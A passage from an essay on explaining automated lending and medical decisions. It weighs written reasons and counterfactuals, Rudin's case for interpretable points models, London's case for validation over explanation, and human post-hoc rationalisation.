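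A lender's own explanation can be good evidence against it, even though Bordt and colleagues are right that it is weak evidence in the lender's favour. Dun & Bradstreet's information conflicted with the refusal, and the Austrian court treated the conflict as a clear indication that the information was wrong. A company that has to commit to a reason in writing gives the other side something to test. Counterfactuals are especially useful because the applicant can test one herself. If the lender promises in its letter to approve her once she pays off 3,000, and she does so but is refused again with everything else unchanged, she can show that the lender contradicted itself without seeing any code. A lender that gives only a list of factors does not run this risk.

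### A readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) proposes avoiding the problem by replacing black boxes with models people can read. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate. One of her examples is a short set of rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

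The loan example partly supports her. The lender's score is already readable, but two accurate letters give different reasons, so a readable model doesn't settle which reason is the "main" one. It does make that question less important, because the lender could send the applicant the whole points table with her entries filled in. The applicant would find the stranger's missed payment, see what paying off her debt would achieve and know how many points she lost for her address. That one page would serve the first three purposes in the table of options better than a ranked list and a counterfactual together. The Court of Justice ruled out complex formulas, but a short table of points would seem concise and intelligible enough.

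Lenders have reasons to object. Competitors could copy the table, and applicants could move debts around for a week to gain points. A readable model may also be less accurate in some cases. A drop of 2 percentage points in accuracy would mean 200 more wrong decisions in 10,000, including refusals of some people who would have repaid. But Rudin's claim is strongest for this kind of data, where each entry in the table already means something. It is much less clear that anyone can write a points table for the pixels of an X-ray. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. This rule would at least oblige the lender to build a readable model and compare the two.

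### Testing instead of reasons

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, questions whether we need reasons at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had good evidence that it worked, though they didn't know how. In his view, doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why, and theories about why have often been wrong. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to prefer a less accurate system because someone can explain it, and that patients need careful testing of how accurate and reliable a system is for a particular use. Ghassemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because current explanation methods are weak, and they want thorough validation in the settings where hospitals use a system.

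This is persuasive for deciding whether to use a system. A trial with thousands of patients is better evidence about a pneumonia model than any number of heat maps, and a comparison of approval rates is better evidence about discrimination than any number of letters. It is less persuasive for someone who believes a decision about her was wrong. If a lender's model is right 95% of the time, five applicants in every hundred get the wrong answer, and the test results don't identify them. No validation study would find our applicant's problem, a stranger's missed payment, but she could find it in minutes if she knew where to look.

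Lending models are also harder to test than medical ones. A hospital can follow up patients the model cleared and find out who had pneumonia, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender's accuracy figures are therefore least reliable for the people who have a complaint. London's examples mostly concern doctors and patients who want the same outcome. When interests conflict, the applicant would also have to trust the lender's tests, and this raises Bordt and colleagues' problem again unless someone independent runs them.

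### Don't people do the same?

Human decision-makers also give reasons afterwards, and those reasons aren't always the true ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but when asked why, they mentioned qualities of the stockings and denied that position had influenced them. Similarly, a loan officer who rejects an applicant because he dislikes her accent may sincerely believe that her debts were the reason. It seems unfair to reject such reasons from software if we accept them from people.

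The comparison is fair, but I don't think it supports a lower standard for software.<br>
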